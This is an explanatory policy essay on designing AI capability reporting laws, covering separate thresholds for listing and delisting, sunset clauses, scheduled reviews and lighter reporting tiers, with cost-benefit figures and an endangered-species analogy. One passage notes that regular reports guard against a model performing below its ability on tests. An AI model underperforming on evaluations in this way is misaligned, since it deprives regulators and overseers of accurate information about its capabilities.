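Using the same threshold to add and remove a category is simple and fair, but it can be wasteful. If the estimated chance of harm moves between 3% and 5% from year to year, a regulator with a 4% threshold would keep removing and restoring the category, and developers might have to rebuild their reporting systems each time. Setting the removal threshold slightly below the addition threshold avoids this. The legislature could use one criterion for both decisions and tell the regulator to take account of set-up costs.

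Sunset clauses make the regulator justify keeping old entries, but they also allow a listing to expire without anyone examining the danger, as apparently happened with the control on satellite-image software. A better clause would require the regulator to publish its reasons for not renewing a listing. The law could also postpone expiry if developers had withheld relevant test results.

Scheduled reviews are safer but easier to neglect. The Endangered Species Act requires one at least every five years, which would be much too slow for AI. The EPA's experience with its petition deadline suggests that missing a review must have consequences. For example, developers could switch to shorter reports until the regulator completed the review, which would pressure officials without cutting off the data.

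Lighter reporting is useful in many other cases too. Suppose a short yearly report costs $500,000 instead of $2 million, and averts $30 million of losses instead of $50 million if the capability is hazardous. The short report is worth having if the chance that the capability is hazardous is above 0.5/30, or about 1.7%. Full reporting costs another $1.5 million and averts another $20 million, so it is worth the extra money only if that chance is above 7.5%. Under the original calculation, a capability with a 3% chance of being hazardous would have come off the list, but now its developers would keep sending short reports. A capability with a 5% chance would have stayed under full reporting, so its developers would save money by sending short reports instead.

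The endangered species list has a similar intermediate step, because a species can move from "endangered" to "threatened". Since August 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service has had to write separate protections for each newly threatened species. National Law Review notes that the agency intends to issue these protections with the new status but has no deadline. An AI law could prevent a gap in reporting by keeping the full duty in force until the lighter one is ready.

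A low reporting threshold gives the regulator time to act before a capability becomes dangerous. For the government-run AI project mentioned earlier, Hastings-Woodhouse would set reporting thresholds very conservatively while testing methods are immature. Staff would also report at regular intervals and whenever the project scaled up computation by a set amount, so officials would not depend on capability tests alone. If a law required the same regular reports, officials would receive them even if a model performed below its ability on tests. The gap between the reporting and danger thresholds should be narrower where tests are reliable, because every harmless model above the reporting threshold produces another report.

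The remedies can be combined. Suppose a legislature lists the ability to help with a type of cyberattack in 2027 and requires a review every two years. By 2029 software makers are repairing flaws much faster, and the regulator lowers its estimate of the chance that the capability is still hazardous to 5%. On the figures above, the regulator would move developers to short yearly reports. If a developer's 2030 report described a model that could attack faster than software makers could repair flaws, the regulator could restore full reporting without starting a new listing. If the estimate instead fell to 1% by 2031, the regulator could delete the category.
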